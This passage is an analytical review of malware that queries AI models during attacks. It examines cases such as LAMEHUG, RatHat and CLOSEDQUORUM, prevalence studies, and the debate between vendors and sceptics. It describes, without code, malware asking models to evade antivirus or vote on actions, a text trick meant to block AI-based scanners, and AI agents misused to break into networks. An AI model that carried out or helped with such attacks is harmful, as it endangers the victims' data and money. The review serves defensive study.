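Talos researcher Ryan Fetterman applies the argument to malware itself. In September 2026 he described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program designed to let several commercial models choose its next action. In Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move*, he calls it "an early and limited example" but says it makes the threat concrete and shows defenders which signals to look for. He calls the transfer of work from attackers to AI "effort displacement" and expects its effects to grow as it reaches more stages of a break-in.

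Fetterman advises preparing now, while the examples are still crude. He sees "an open window" in which defenders can study the change and develop detections before such malware becomes more capable and common. Talos also released CAIRN, an open-source tool that looks for signs of AI use in malware, such as embedded prompts or the addresses of AI providers. It uses data about the files, so researchers don't have to download or run them.

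Talos has some evidence that techniques in this area can spread quickly. It traced one trick, a piece of text meant to stop AI-based scanners from analysing a file, to a security instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The trick appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild. But malware can carry such text without calling a model, so the example supports Fetterman's forecast only indirectly.

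The case for preparing early holds even if today's samples work poorly. Studying a few crude programs takes few resources, and defenders would have less time to do it after a serious attack. It is a weaker argument for spending heavily, because neither Google nor Talos can say how soon these programs will improve.

Both companies sell security products. Google published its November findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a service that uses Gemini to defend against autonomous attacks. Hultquist's advice that companies "embrace agentic defence" fits that product. But PromptSpy's developers chose Gemini, and Google gains little from telling the public that criminals use its model. As Gemini's provider, Google can also investigate misuse of the model in ways that outside researchers can't.

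### The case against the alarm

Hutchins became known in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, ransomware that spread between computers by itself. He now works with the threat-intelligence analyst Aaron Walton at Expel, a company that detects break-ins for its customers. Scholes (2026) set out both men's views in *AI malware*, published on Expel's blog in May. Hutchins developed his own in *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on his MalwareTech website in September.

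Skeptics note that attackers were doing very well before generative AI. Hutchins points to the Morris worm of 1988, which infected a tenth of the internet in under a day, and to SQL Slammer, which in 2003 doubled its victims every 8.5 seconds. By his figures, WannaCry reached between 3 and 16 million computers. Emotet, which police took down in January 2021, had infected 1.6 million and could reply to unanswered emails in a victim's name. Security companies now warn of attacks that run without a human, but Hutchins says the internet has had them for decades.

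These programs acted on their own but followed fixed rules, so they are only a partial answer to the argument from Google and Talos about malware whose behaviour isn't fixed in advance. Hutchins replies that fixed rules are usually enough. He says the routes from one infected computer to control of a whole company network vary little, and that attackers could probably automate them with a simple script. He thinks they mostly haven't bothered because their manual attacks already succeed.

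Hutchins also disputes that AI explains why attackers are getting faster. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to get from their first foothold in a network to another machine or a more powerful account. The average was 29 minutes in 2025. He notes that the average had been falling since before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence that AI caused the later falls.

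Other sceptics point to simpler attacks. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O’Flaherty that large companies still lose months of business because somebody phoned a service desk and asked for a password reset. He called Google's November 2025 discoveries "pretty minor".

The sceptics also think the new malware is worse than older tools at the same tasks. Malware that rewrites its own code to avoid recognition has existed for decades, and criminals can buy good tools for this. Security companies responded by adopting behavioural detection, which recognises malware by what it does on a device rather than by what its code looks like. Hutchins sees no reason for criminals to replace a working tool with a worse one "just because it uses AI". PROMPTFLUX, one of Google's samples, prompted Gemini for help avoiding antivirus software, and he objected that Gemini wasn't able to provide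 it.

Language models are also slow compared with ordinary code. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer a greeting. Most criminals want something cheap that works, and he says they can usually rent it from other criminals for less than it would cost to build and maintain their own AI system.

Hutchins told Scholes that he had tested how much AI helps people write malware. When he played a beginner, the results mostly didn't work. When he played someone with moderate skill, the model tended to use common techniques, which antivirus programs are most likely to catch. When he played an expert, he saved some time but found nothing new. Scholes sums this up as "a lower floor, not a higher ceiling", meaning that more people can carry out attacks but the best attacks have not improved. The article doesn't give the number of trials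 or name the models. The test was also about writing malware, so we can learn little from it about a program like PromptSpy, which uses a model to read a screen.

A later report weakened one part of the May case. Hutchins said that language models "can't truly think or reason", and the article concluded that a complete attack still needed human direction. Two months later, Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from end to end. Hutchins's September essay does not rely on that part of the case and puts more weight on cost.

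Hutchins bases his cost estimate on a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI models. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no defenders. The model took full control in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human attackers. He also reports that the success rate was still rising when the model reached its spending limit. The figures cover one model on one budget, and a better or cheaper model could quickly weaken this argument.

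### Where the money goes

Hutchins mainly objects that alarm about AI leads companies to buy the wrong things. His September essay attacks vendors of the "AI SOC", a security operations centre in which AI agents largely replace the people who watch for alerts. He argues that faster alerts help little if a company then takes hours to shut an attacker out. He would rather companies protect stored passwords, restrict which computers can connect to each other and automatically isolate a machine when an alert is clearly serious. These measures hinder an attacker whether or not AI is involved.

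This advice is for company networks and would do little for someone with PromptSpy on their phone. However, PromptSpy relies on ordinary deception, which fits the sceptics' case.

Hutchins also thinks news coverage distorts people's sense of the risk, because any attack that involves AI makes headlines while ordinary phishing is too common to report. He gives the weeks of industry excitement over PromptLock as an example.

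A working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management has added to the sceptics' distrust. It was about "AI-driven" ransomware and counted WannaCry as AI-powered. Hutchins, one of the researchers who checked it, told Scholes that "not a single claim in this report is factual". MIT Sloan eventually withdrew the paper, but according to Scholes, executives had already used it to justify spending on security.

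Scholes explains the paper's error by saying that the first generative AI model launched in November 2022, five years after WannaCry. ChatGPT launched that month, but Hutchins's essay mentions that some people had access to the earlier GPT-3 in 2020. WannaCry came before both, so the paper was still wrong.

The episode is a good reason to check claims attached to a famous name. It gives little reason to dismiss ESET's or Google's findings, because both companies published detailed analyses that other researchers can check. Hutchins's essay also makes a wider accusation, that marketing staff at security companies changed researchers' articles until the researchers no longer agreed with the conclusions. He says researchers told him this, but he doesn't name them or their companies, so outsiders can't check it.

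Expel has its own commercial interest. It sells detection, so it benefits when customers believe that good detection already deals with AI-written malware, and it competes with the AI SOC companies that Hutchins criticises. But Hutchins also argues that businesses rely too much on monitoring services and should secure their own networks first, which does not obviously help Expel sell its monitoring service.

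### Agreement and disagreement

The three sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. None thinks the known samples are very good, and all agree that attackers are seriously using AI. Walton has himself tracked attackers who used Claude to coordinate work across a victim's systems. Google and Hutchins both see the cost of AI as an obstacle for criminals.

Hultquist and Hutchins also describe what AI has changed in similar terms. In November 2026 Hultquist told Hindustan Times that attackers mostly "aren't using new groundbreaking methods" but work much faster and at a much larger scale. Two months earlier Hutchins had told companies to expect "just faster versions of what already exists". Hultquist concludes that defenders need their own AI agents, while Hutchins thinks they should fix the weaknesses that attackers keep using. Hutchins does not rule out a change, and promises to be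 "the first to raise the alarm" if major AI attacks arrive.

Google, ESET and Hutchins disagree about whether anybody attacks real victims with malware that calls a model. Google says it has seen this happen, while ESET has one unexplained detection of PromptSpy. Hutchins accepts that some AI-powered attacks happen but considers them extremely rare.

Researchers also disagree about whether calling a model gives malware any new ability. ESET points to PromptSpy's potential to work on almost any phone, while Google and Talos point to malware that chooses its actions while it runs. Hutchins thinks ordinary code usually does the same work faster and more reliably.

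The third disagreement is about whether relying on an outside model helps or hurts attackers, and the sides differ from those in the first two. As Štefanko noted, a model update can break such malware. David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that the dependence makes it "distinctly more prone to failure", and that Google had already disabled the API keys used by the samples Google found. Talos sees an advantage for attackers, because malware that gets its instructions from commercial models may not need a command-and-control server, which defenders could find and block.

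## Has such malware reached real victims?

Google and Hutchins could both be right, since attacks on real victims can happen and still be extremely rare. Only counts can show how rare they are. Three security companies published figures on AI and malware in 2026, but none set out to count the victims of malware that calls a model.

### Unit 42: 12 files out of 405

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looks most like a direct answer. Unit 42 gathered 405 different files from VirusTotal, published research and the company's own file-analysis service. It included any file that had AI in its workings, delivery or branding, from ransomware driven by a model to cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. Unit 42 then searched for these files in telemetry from customers' devices, excluding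 test accounts, and found 12 of them, or 3%. A separate search of files that customers' firewalls and devices had sent for analysis found 15 to 20, or about 4%.

Most of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers believe was written partly with a model's help. (The text gives the number of versions as seven, but the list of files has eight, which brings the total to 12.) The others were a fake recipe app, a fake Dropbox installer, a program that steals information and a file posing as part of a Chinese security product. Unit 42 included the last because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait.

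Unit 42 doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling an AI model while running, or say how many of the 405 do. So it didn't confirm any case of the malware ESET warned about on a customer's device, but we can't tell how many such programs it was looking for.

A bigger problem is that Unit 42 published the study on 25 August 2026, but its device data runs only from December 2024 to June 2025. That is before Ukraine reported LAMEHUG, before ESET found PromptLock and long before PromptSpy was known. Some of the 405 files may not have existed when the data ended. Unit 42 mentions ransomware with a ransom address from the first block of bitcoin's ledger, which sounds a lot like PromptLock and its Nakamoto address. If PromptLock was in the set, the search had almost no chance of finding it on a device, because ESET discovered it on VirusTotal about two months after the data ended. The results describe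 early 2025, although Unit 42 presents them as the current state of AI malware.

The 3% is also a share of files, so it is a poor guide to the number of people affected. The fake recipe app was one file out of 405, yet it turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. But Unit 42 says Palo Alto's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, so a sample's presence on a device didn't mean it had done any harm there.

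Unit 42's search method is another reason to expect an undercount. The team searched for each file by its digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file at all. Criminals often make new versions of their malware, and FunkSec's developer built at least seven in six days. A search for known fingerprints would miss any version that nobody had collected.

Unit 42 concludes that about 97% of the samples "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal". A sandbox is an isolated system for running suspicious files safely. The data shows only that Palo Alto's customers did not encounter those exact files during the period. Some of the files use an AI brand, and Unit 42 itself says these are real threats to anyone who downloads them.

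It has better evidence that many of the files came from researchers. Some had settings that pointed to the developer's own computer, or had been uploaded to VirusTotal only once, by a university or research organisation. Others had been uploaded several times by the same organisation during office hours, as a security team would do when testing its defences.

### Arctic Wolf: 8% of 22,331 files

Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched several malware repositories for files from February 2025 to February 2026 and built a much larger collection. It included the 22,331 files that matched one of its rules for text or code that suggests AI use. The most common match, at 30%, was for emoji in simple Windows scripts. About 8%, or roughly 1,800 files, matched the rule for code that contacts an AI model while the program runs, and about 7% matched the rule for API keys written into the code.

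The 8% is therefore a share of files that already looked AI-related. The share among all malware must be far smaller, since most malware would never have entered the study.

A match shows only that a file contains a certain kind of code, not that the code worked, that the key was valid or that anybody received the file. Arctic Wolf calls much of the run-time use of AI it saw "relatively primitive", such as making up names and writing messages. A program that uses a model to write its ransom note would probably match, even though the model doesn't control what the program does. Some of the AI-written files in the collection couldn't run because they tried to load a software component that doesn't exist.

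Arctic Wolf's researchers examined 92 files by hand, chosen to cover different programming languages and unusual features, so their results can't be used to estimate how often the run-time rule was right about the other files. Antivirus products that rely on known signatures had not flagged 39% of the files in the full collection. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign of new or evasive malware, and it may be right about many of them. But plenty of harmless scripts contain emoji and long comments, so some of the unflagged files may not be malware.

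Arctic Wolf also writes that "a growing subset" of malware uses AI while running. Its monthly figures count all matching files together, so they can't show whether that subset grew. The total rose from 155 in February 2025 to 2,454 in August, then fluctuated and was 1,321 in February 2026. Arctic Wolf warns that these counts are incomplete, but they don't look like steady growth.

The company could link only 1.4% of the files, a little over 300, to known attackers or targeted attacks. It doesn't say whether any of those were among the 8%, and it gives no figures on victims.

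### Why 3% and 8% can both be true

Unit 42's 3% and Arctic Wolf's 8% measure different properties, and a file can have either one without the other. The 3% is the share of AI-linked files that turned up on customers' devices, while the 8% is the share of AI-linked files with code for contacting a model.

If both percentages held for a set of 1,000 AI-linked files, 80 would contain code for calling a model and 30 would have reached a customer. Anywhere from none to 30 files could be in both groups. Multiplying the percentages gives two or three files, but this assumes that files that call a model reach customers as often as other AI-linked files. Unit 42's 12 files don't support this assumption, since none of them is known to call a model.

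An infection rate is the number of infected devices divided by the number of devices observed over a stated period. Neither study can provide one, because both use collections of files that grow whenever a researcher uploads an experiment. If ten universities uploaded their own versions of PromptLock, Arctic Wolf's 8% could rise and Unit 42's 3% could fall without any attack taking place.

### Sophos: a year of customer cases

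The security company Sophos runs a managed detection service that monitors customers' systems and responds to attacks. Staff tag cases that seem to involve AI, and Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the tagged cases from 2 July 2025 to 29 June 2026.

Of 86 tagged cases, 34 were real attacks involving AI. Another 25 were legitimate AI coding tools that had set off alarms, and 27 only happened to contain an AI-related word. Sophos added four cases from other investigations, for a total of 38. In 30 of these, the attackers had faked AI software. Typically, someone looking for an AI coding tool landed on an imitation site and followed installation instructions that put malware on their computer. The attackers imitated Claude most often, in 26 cases.

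Sophos says in the review that it had not confirmed any case of malware that calls a model in its own telemetry. This is better evidence than Unit 42's because the review period includes the months after LAMEHUG, PromptLock and PromptSpy became public.

Attackers did use AI as a tool in three of the 38 cases, with a person in charge each time. One used an AI coding tool to work on evading security software. Another had a coding agent build a program for controlling victims' computers, and Sophos could follow the work in the project's public history. The third case was a ransomware attack in which the malware encrypted its own ransom note, so the victim couldn't read the demand. Sophos suspects that a model wrote the tools used in that attack, but the evidence is circumstantial.

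Sophos's breakdown implies that its tagging system caught fake AI software but missed all three cases in which an attacker had used AI, which were among the four cases its analysts added. The system might also miss malware that calls a model, especially at a company whose staff use AI services all day. Sophos doesn't say how many devices it monitored, so it's hard to judge how much weight to give to its finding no such malware.

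### LAMEHUG

The best-documented example of such malware being used against real targets is LAMEHUG, which Google calls PromptSteal. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, uncovered the campaign on 10 July 2025, according to Resilience Media. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* reported that CERT-UA published its findings a week later.

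The targets were in Ukraine's security and defence sector. According to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from CERT-UA's parent agency, the attackers emailed government bodies from an account they had hacked, posing as a ministry representative. The attachment looked like a document but contained the malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group also described a version that posed as an AI image generator and guided the user through making pictures while it worked in the background.

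LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model that writes code, through the AI platform Hugging Face. It prompted the model for Windows commands to gather information about the computer and its network and to collect the user's documents. It ran the commands without checking them, then sent the results to a server the attackers controlled. Google thinks the attackers probably used stolen credentials to access the model.

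CERT-UA linked the campaign with "moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group run by Russian intelligence. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) pointed out that CERT-UA gave no reasons. Google, which tracks the group itself, also named APT28, without a qualifier. Their agreement makes the attribution more credible, though Google knew of CERT-UA's work and may have partly relied on it.

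Much less is public about whether the attack worked. The Ukrainian notice describes what LAMEHUG would collect from an infected computer, but not how many people opened the attachment or whether the attackers got any documents. Google called the attack its "first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations". This means the attackers used the malware on real targets, which no one has shown for PromptSpy, but it doesn't establish whether they succeeded.

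Two findings hint that the malware has reached real victims. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attack methods, says that victims have "executed" the malware by interacting with the attachments. Taken literally, this means at least one person ran it. But the catalogue draws on other organisations' reports and files this behaviour under a standard heading, so the wording is weak evidence. Google also found newer versions that were harder to analyse and contacted the attackers in a different way. The developers evidently thought the program was worth more work, either because it had been useful or because defenders had begun to catch it.

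The lack of a victim count isn't evidence that there were no victims, because Ukraine has an obvious reason not to announce which defence documents Russia has stolen.

In November 2025, Google marked QuietVault, as well as LAMEHUG, as "observed in operations". QuietVault steals login credentials from software developers and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. It therefore fits the definition of malware that calls a model, even though the attackers don't have to supply the model. In the same list, Google classed PromptLock and PROMPTFLUX as experimental.

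Other malware reported in Ukraine is easy to confuse with LAMEHUG. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that hackers linked to Russia were sending "AI-enabled malware" to Ukrainian organisations, and named CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. Both contain useless AI-generated code meant to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for instance, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. Google doesn't describe either program as using a model while it runs, so they are examples of malware written with AI help.

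Security specialists still cite LAMEHUG as an example. Sophos cited it in its review, and Lindsay Kaye, head of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, cited it in a November interview with Help Net Security, *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026). If well-documented attacks of this kind were common, specialists would probably have had a newer example by then.

### Cases since September 2026

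Researchers have described several more programs since September, including RatHat, VOLTA-AUTODOXER and the unfinished CLOSEDQUORUM. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes VOLTA-AUTODOXER, which Cisco Talos analysed. The malware steals passwords, payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers and builds a profile of the victim. It then sends the profile to a model, by default Anthropic's Claude, and asks which of the victim's assets would bring in the most money.

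VOLTA is a borderline case in any count of malware that calls a model. It contacts a model while running on the victim's computer, but it passes the answer to the criminal instead of acting on it. It can also send the stolen data without contacting the model.

The program looks like a product for sale, with settings that each buyer fills in before receiving a personal copy, but there appears to be no public count of victims. A search like Unit 42's would miss these copies, since each would have its own fingerprint.

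Symantec, another security company, has clearer evidence of an attempted attack. In the summer of 2026 it set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reported that an attack tool sent the decoy its full instructions, apparently treating it as a working model. The instructions told the model to find targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

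The decoy recorded the instructions but did not carry them out, so the incident shows only an attempted break-in. It is also an example of an attack run by an AI agent, not of malware that calls a model. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests in all, but most came from people looking for exposed AI services or trying stolen keys, so the total is not a count of attacks by this tool.

There is much better evidence of harm from attacks run with AI agents or chatbots. Kravchenko reported in *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies who used its AI to attack Ukraine* that hackers linked to the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard used Claude against more than 20 organisations between December 2025 and August 2026. The targets included government bodies, military organisations and drone manufacturers, and the hackers took hundreds of gigabytes of data. Nobody has published nearly as much detail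 about LAMEHUG. Part of the reason is presumably that Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing on its own service.

### A count that would settle the question

A large security company could largely answer this question by counting devices instead of files. It would count those on which a malicious program had contacted a model and acted on the reply since July 2025, excluding machines that belong to researchers or testers. It would have to search for this behaviour rather than known fingerprints to catch altered copies. It would also need to separate the attacks its products blocked from those in which the malware received a reply and did damage.

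The company would then have to say how many devices it had monitored. Finding no cases on a thousand devices would mean very little. But if a company monitored a million typical devices for a year and could recognise every case, finding none would put the true rate below about three per million devices a year, with 95% confidence. Sophos may have the data for such an estimate, but its review doesn't give the number of devices.

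Even a good estimate of this kind could miss an espionage campaign like LAMEHUG, which targeted a small number of government offices that may not use the company's products. A few stolen defence documents could also matter more than thousands of infected home computers. The useful figures for such cases would be how many recipients ran the attachment and how many of their computers sent documents out, which only the Ukrainian investigators are likely to know.

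The companies that run the models may be able to see how often the malware's API key was used and from which networks, which could also help show whether it reached real victims. Researchers testing the malware would inflate the count, and a provider would see nothing if the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own server. Google could check this for PromptSpy, but it hasn't said how much the malware's API keys were used. A few requests before ESET's announcement would suggest that the developers were only testing it, while thousands from phones in Argentina would mean that ESET, with its single detection, had missed nearly all of the victims.

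## Does calling a model give malware new abilities?

Malware can call a model without gaining much from it. A useful test is whether a program without a model could do the same job about as well. LAMEHUG probably didn't need a model, because its developers could have written the commands for collecting documents and system information into the program themselves.

Few other cases have been documented. Ryan Fetterman of Cisco Talos expected to find dozens of examples of malware that calls an AI model, but he found nine families, several of them researchers' proofs of concept, according to Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026). After months of searching, he identified another 20 samples that nobody had reported publicly. In the cases with published details, the model mostly finds buttons on a screen, sorts stolen data, rewrites the malware's code or decides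 what the malware does next.

### Finding the right button

RatHat is an Android trojan that steals bank logins. Like PromptSpy, it uses a model to find things on the phone's screen, but there is much better evidence that criminals use RatHat. The mobile security company Zimperium published its analysis of RatHat on 16 September 2026.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that RatHat's operators promote fake download pages through malicious advertisements, text messages and online forums. Some of the pages offer what looks like a popular streaming app or the Chrome browser. Victims have to install the app themselves and give it Accessibility access, so RatHat depends on deception as much as PromptSpy does.

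*From BlackCat to Panda Workshop*, by the fraud-detection software company Cleafy, has the best public information on RatHat's spread. Cleafy found parallel campaigns in Europe, Latin America and South-East Asia. It also traced nearly 100 installations since April 2026 of the control panel that criminals use to manage infected phones. Nearly half were on a single network in Singapore. The panels restrict what their users can do, which suggests to Cleafy that the developers rent RatHat out and give each customer a panel. The number of panels doesn't show how many victims there are, because one panel might control thousands of phones or none, but nearly 100 panels would be very odd for a proof of concept.

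The link to China is tentative. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the main evidence for it in Zimperium's analysis was that RatHat's prompts are in Mandarin. Cleafy has since found that all three generations of the control panel are in simplified Chinese, which makes it more likely that the developers work in Chinese. But if they rent the malware out, the people using it to steal money could be anywhere.

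Accounts differ on how much RatHat relies on AI. Arntz wrote that it uses a model to decide where to tap "rather than following a hardcoded script". According to Cleafy, which compared samples from late 2025 to September 2026, RatHat tries its ordinary automation first and calls Gemini only when that fails, for example on an unfamiliar brand of phone or in an unfamiliar language. The model then returns the position of a button, the text on it or an instruction to scroll. If Cleafy is right, RatHat's developers use ordinary code for most of this job and the model only for phones they hadn't prepared for.

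RatHat does most of its damage without AI. It covers banking apps with fake login screens, intercepts text messages and one-time codes, and can restore itself after the user deletes it. It works out a phone's PIN by comparing where the owner's finger touched the screen with known keypad layouts. Arntz considers this perhaps its most novel ability. It also turns on an Android feature meant for app developers, which gives it more control over the phone than apps normally have. Zimperium's *Threat Intelligence* page describes RatHat as "AI-powered", but the abilities listed in its short introduction are all conventional.

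Other malware takes control of phones in much the same way without a model. The security company Group-IB described RedHook, Android malware that uses prewritten taps to turn on the same developer feature. RedHook's developers also wrote separate routines for seven brands of phone, including Samsung and Xiaomi, though the version Group-IB analysed never used them. Ordinary code may need a new routine for each brand, and a model could save developers that work.

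*Suspected Chinese-speaking hackers spy on Android phones in Romania, UAE* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a more recent example, TZRat, which ESET discovered in late September. TZRat accepts more than 100 commands and lets its operators watch the victim's screen live. Antoniuk doesn't mention any use of AI, which ESET would presumably have highlighted, given how much attention it paid to PromptSpy.

Cleafy is more worried about what this use of a model could lead to. Some banking trojans contain an automated transfer system, which sends money from inside the victim's own banking app without a person operating it. These systems have taken a lot of work to build because developers had to write a script for each bank's app. Zimperium (2025) described one called RatOn, which could make fraudulent transfers by itself but targeted only one banking app, a Czech one. Cleafy argues that a model that can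 read any screen may remove most of that work.

This is the best candidate so far for a new ability that a model would add, since no developer can write and maintain scripts for every bank in the world. But it is still a forecast. None of the RatHat samples made a fraudulent transfer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RatHat's Evolving C2 Panel Points to Malware-as-a-Service Model*. A banking app is also harder for a model to operate than a settings menu, because it may require extra confirmation and a wrong tap could alert the victim or the bank. Cleafy sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it benefits if banks prepare early.

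### Sorting stolen data

RatHat's operators also use Gemini away from the victim's phone. Their newest control panel has the model estimate each victim's bank balance from stolen text messages, then sorts the phones into high-value and mid-value groups. This lets the operators choose whom to rob without checking every phone by hand. Cleafy stressed that the model helps pick the victims and doesn't carry out the fraud.

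Other malware tools have similar features. Zimperium reported that another Android program, ArcticRAT, uses xAI's Grok model to search stolen text messages for one-time codes and balances. ThreatRoundup's *Zhuque* (2026) describes a control panel on at least 115 servers that can send victims' photos to a model to look for cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases. The security company RST Cloud found this feature by reading the panel's code and didn't see anybody use it. RST Cloud also linked Zhuque to RatHat's panel with moderate confidence, but noted that leaked or copied code could explain the resemblance.

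Ordinary software can find most one-time codes, because they are short numbers in messages with predictable wording. Balances are harder to find, since every bank phrases its messages differently and the victims speak many languages. Photos of handwritten notes are harder still. A person could read all of this, but not for thousands of phones, so for this task a model probably does give criminals an ability they couldn't get cheaply before.

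Calling a model does not necessarily give malware new abilities. In RatHat's case, the model reads and sorts messages that the malware has already stolen by ordinary means, and the request to the model comes from the attackers' panel. The sorting would work just as well if the program on the phone were entirely conventional.

### Rewriting its own code

PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group identified in early June 2025, is a Windows script disguised as an installer. It requests new code from Gemini to get past antivirus software. In one version, the developers had disabled the self-update function, but the program still logged Gemini's replies. Another version included a component to rewrite the whole program every hour. Google concluded that PROMPTFLUX was still in development or testing and couldn't yet compromise a device or network.

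Google nonetheless called the technique "an early and significant indicator" of how criminals would use AI. Antivirus programs recognise known malware partly by its signature, a distinctive pattern in its code. If the code changes every hour, a signature taken from one copy may not match the next.

Hutchins replies that behavioural detection has long dealt with malware of this kind. However often a password-stealing program changes its code, it still has to open the browser's password store and send the passwords to somebody. A security product can watch for those actions without recognising the program. Unit 42 similarly argued in its August 2026 study that AI changes how people write malicious code but not how the code runs.

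Malware needs little AI to change its digital fingerprint. RatHat's control panel can rebuild the malware on a schedule so that each new copy has a different fingerprint, although the underlying program has barely changed since late 2025. Cleafy doesn't describe any use of a model in the rebuilding. This conventional method was part of a working criminal operation, while Google had seen PROMPTFLUX only in testing.

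A model that rewrites malware may also break it, a risk that older tools mostly avoid. Those tools change a program's appearance by fixed rules, which their makers can check in advance. A model may introduce a mistake. In the PromptLock experiment, the smaller model usually got the cipher wrong. A program that rewrites itself every hour would pass such a mistake on to its next copy.

Hutchins's argument is limited because behavioural detection works best when malware keeps doing recognisable things. Google's broader concern is malware that changes its behaviour as well as its appearance, which could be harder to catch. PROMPTFLUX is poor evidence for that concern because it only tried to change its appearance. Ransomware gangs can also get around behavioural detection without AI, by switching off the security software.

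### Deciding what to do next

Letting a model make decisions would be a bigger change than letting it find buttons. In March 2026, Unit 42 published an analysis of two kinds of malware that contacted a model for decisions.

One was a program for stealing information, of which Unit 42 had three very similar samples. It contacted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that was about three years old by then. Unit 42 called the AI features "illusory" and filed the case under "AI theater" because the model's answers made no practical difference. The developer may have hoped to impress buyers or may not have finished the work. A count of all malware that contacts a model would still include this program.

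The other was a dropper that describes the computer to a model and asks whether to infect it. Malware often runs such checks to avoid revealing itself on a researcher's machine, and ordinary code has long been able to do them. RatHat, for example, has four layers of defence against analysis that work without its AI component. A model might flag a combination of details that look innocent separately, which a fixed checklist could miss. But it might also reject a real victim's computer because of an unusual setting. Without figures for both kinds of error, there is no good reason to think the model is better than a checklist.

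CLOSEDQUORUM, the Windows program that Cisco Talos described in September, gives models the most authority of any published case. It can consult up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini), according to *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026). Each model votes for an action from a fixed menu, which Help Net Security summarised as stealing data, injecting code or setting up persistence. The program carries out the action with the most votes, or DeepSeek's choice if there is a tie.

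The publicly available copy had placeholders for the API keys and for the address that would receive the results. Talos could confirm from the code how the voting works but never saw the whole system run, and there are no confirmed victims. There are signs the developer had criminal plans, though. Talos connected the developer to 2025 forum posts about payment-card fraud, and SC Media's *First ‘autonomous AI C2 implant’ uses panel of models to vote* reported that the researchers thought the developer meant to supply the program to other criminals, each with their own keys.

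The vote doesn't seem to add much. A conventional program could work through the three options in a fixed order, since stealing passwords doesn't prevent it from also setting up persistence. A choice matters more when one action rules out another, or when the right action depends on details the developer couldn't predict. Fetterman writes that the attacker made the scheme workable by reducing the decision to a few choices. That is probably true, but having fewer choices also makes it easier to replace the model with a few lines of ordinary code.

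Fetterman argues mainly that AI saves attackers labour, which doesn't require the models to choose especially well. A human operator gets tired and can attend to only so many victims, whereas an AI system "does not go offline when the attacker sleeps". This would help a criminal who now works through infected computers one at a time. But ordinary programs can also run around the clock, and most password-stealing malware collects its data as soon as it starts. To support Fetterman's argument, a model would have to make decisions that currently need a person, and CLOSEDQUORUM's menu allows few of those.

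### What better models change

Hutchins claimed in May 2026 that language models "can't truly think or reason". If he meant that they couldn't plan and carry out an attack, the claim was wrong by the end of the year. The ransomware attack that Sysdig reported in July and the agents in Google's November update are both counterexamples. Even the simulated break-in that Hutchins used for his cost estimate required the model to plan over many steps. Whether such planning counts as "truly" thinking is a philosophical question, and the answer doesn't change the effect on the victim.

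Attackers' own records also suggest that the models are capable. Cisco Talos researchers studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). The hackers used tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini to write malware and look for security flaws. Talos found that novices could produce malicious programs of limited quality, while advanced users built "astonishing capabilities". The gains among advanced users are hard to reconcile with the view on Expel's blog that AI has not improved the best attacks. However, the logs may not be typical, because they came from attackers careless enough to expose them.

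Yet almost all of this evidence concerns models used outside the malware. Malware that calls a model becomes more capable as models improve, but so do the alternatives, which will still be the better choice for many attackers.

The most obvious alternative to calling a model during an attack is to have it write the code beforehand. Arctic Wolf argues that AI makes it faster to turn an idea into a working program, and that novices can now produce malware with features they couldn't have built before. If developers once avoided writing a routine for every brand of phone because it took too long, that reason is weaker now that a model can write the code quickly. The finished routine runs in an instant, costs nothing per victim and does the same thing every time. A developer can also test it before the attack, whereas a model called from a victim's device generates a new answer each time.

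An attacker who needs judgement during a break-in can run an agent from outside, as in the Sysdig case. The agent can compare what it finds on several machines, and the attacker can step in or change the model without replacing anything on the victim's computer. The malware then only has to relay commands, which conventional remote access trojans already do.

Many tasks in malware are also too simple to benefit much from a smarter model. PromptSpy used one of Google's lighter models to find a padlock icon, and a more capable model would find the same icon. A lower price or a faster answer would help more in such cases. Better models might matter for automated bank transfers, where the malware would have to get through a long series of unfamiliar screens without a mistake.

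Hutchins was wrong about the models, but he may still be right about the malware. His September argument, that criminals prefer whatever is cheap and works, can hold even if models are capable, but only if ordinary code stays cheaper or more reliable for the jobs criminals care about. That could change for jobs with too many variations to prepare for.

### Testing with and without the model

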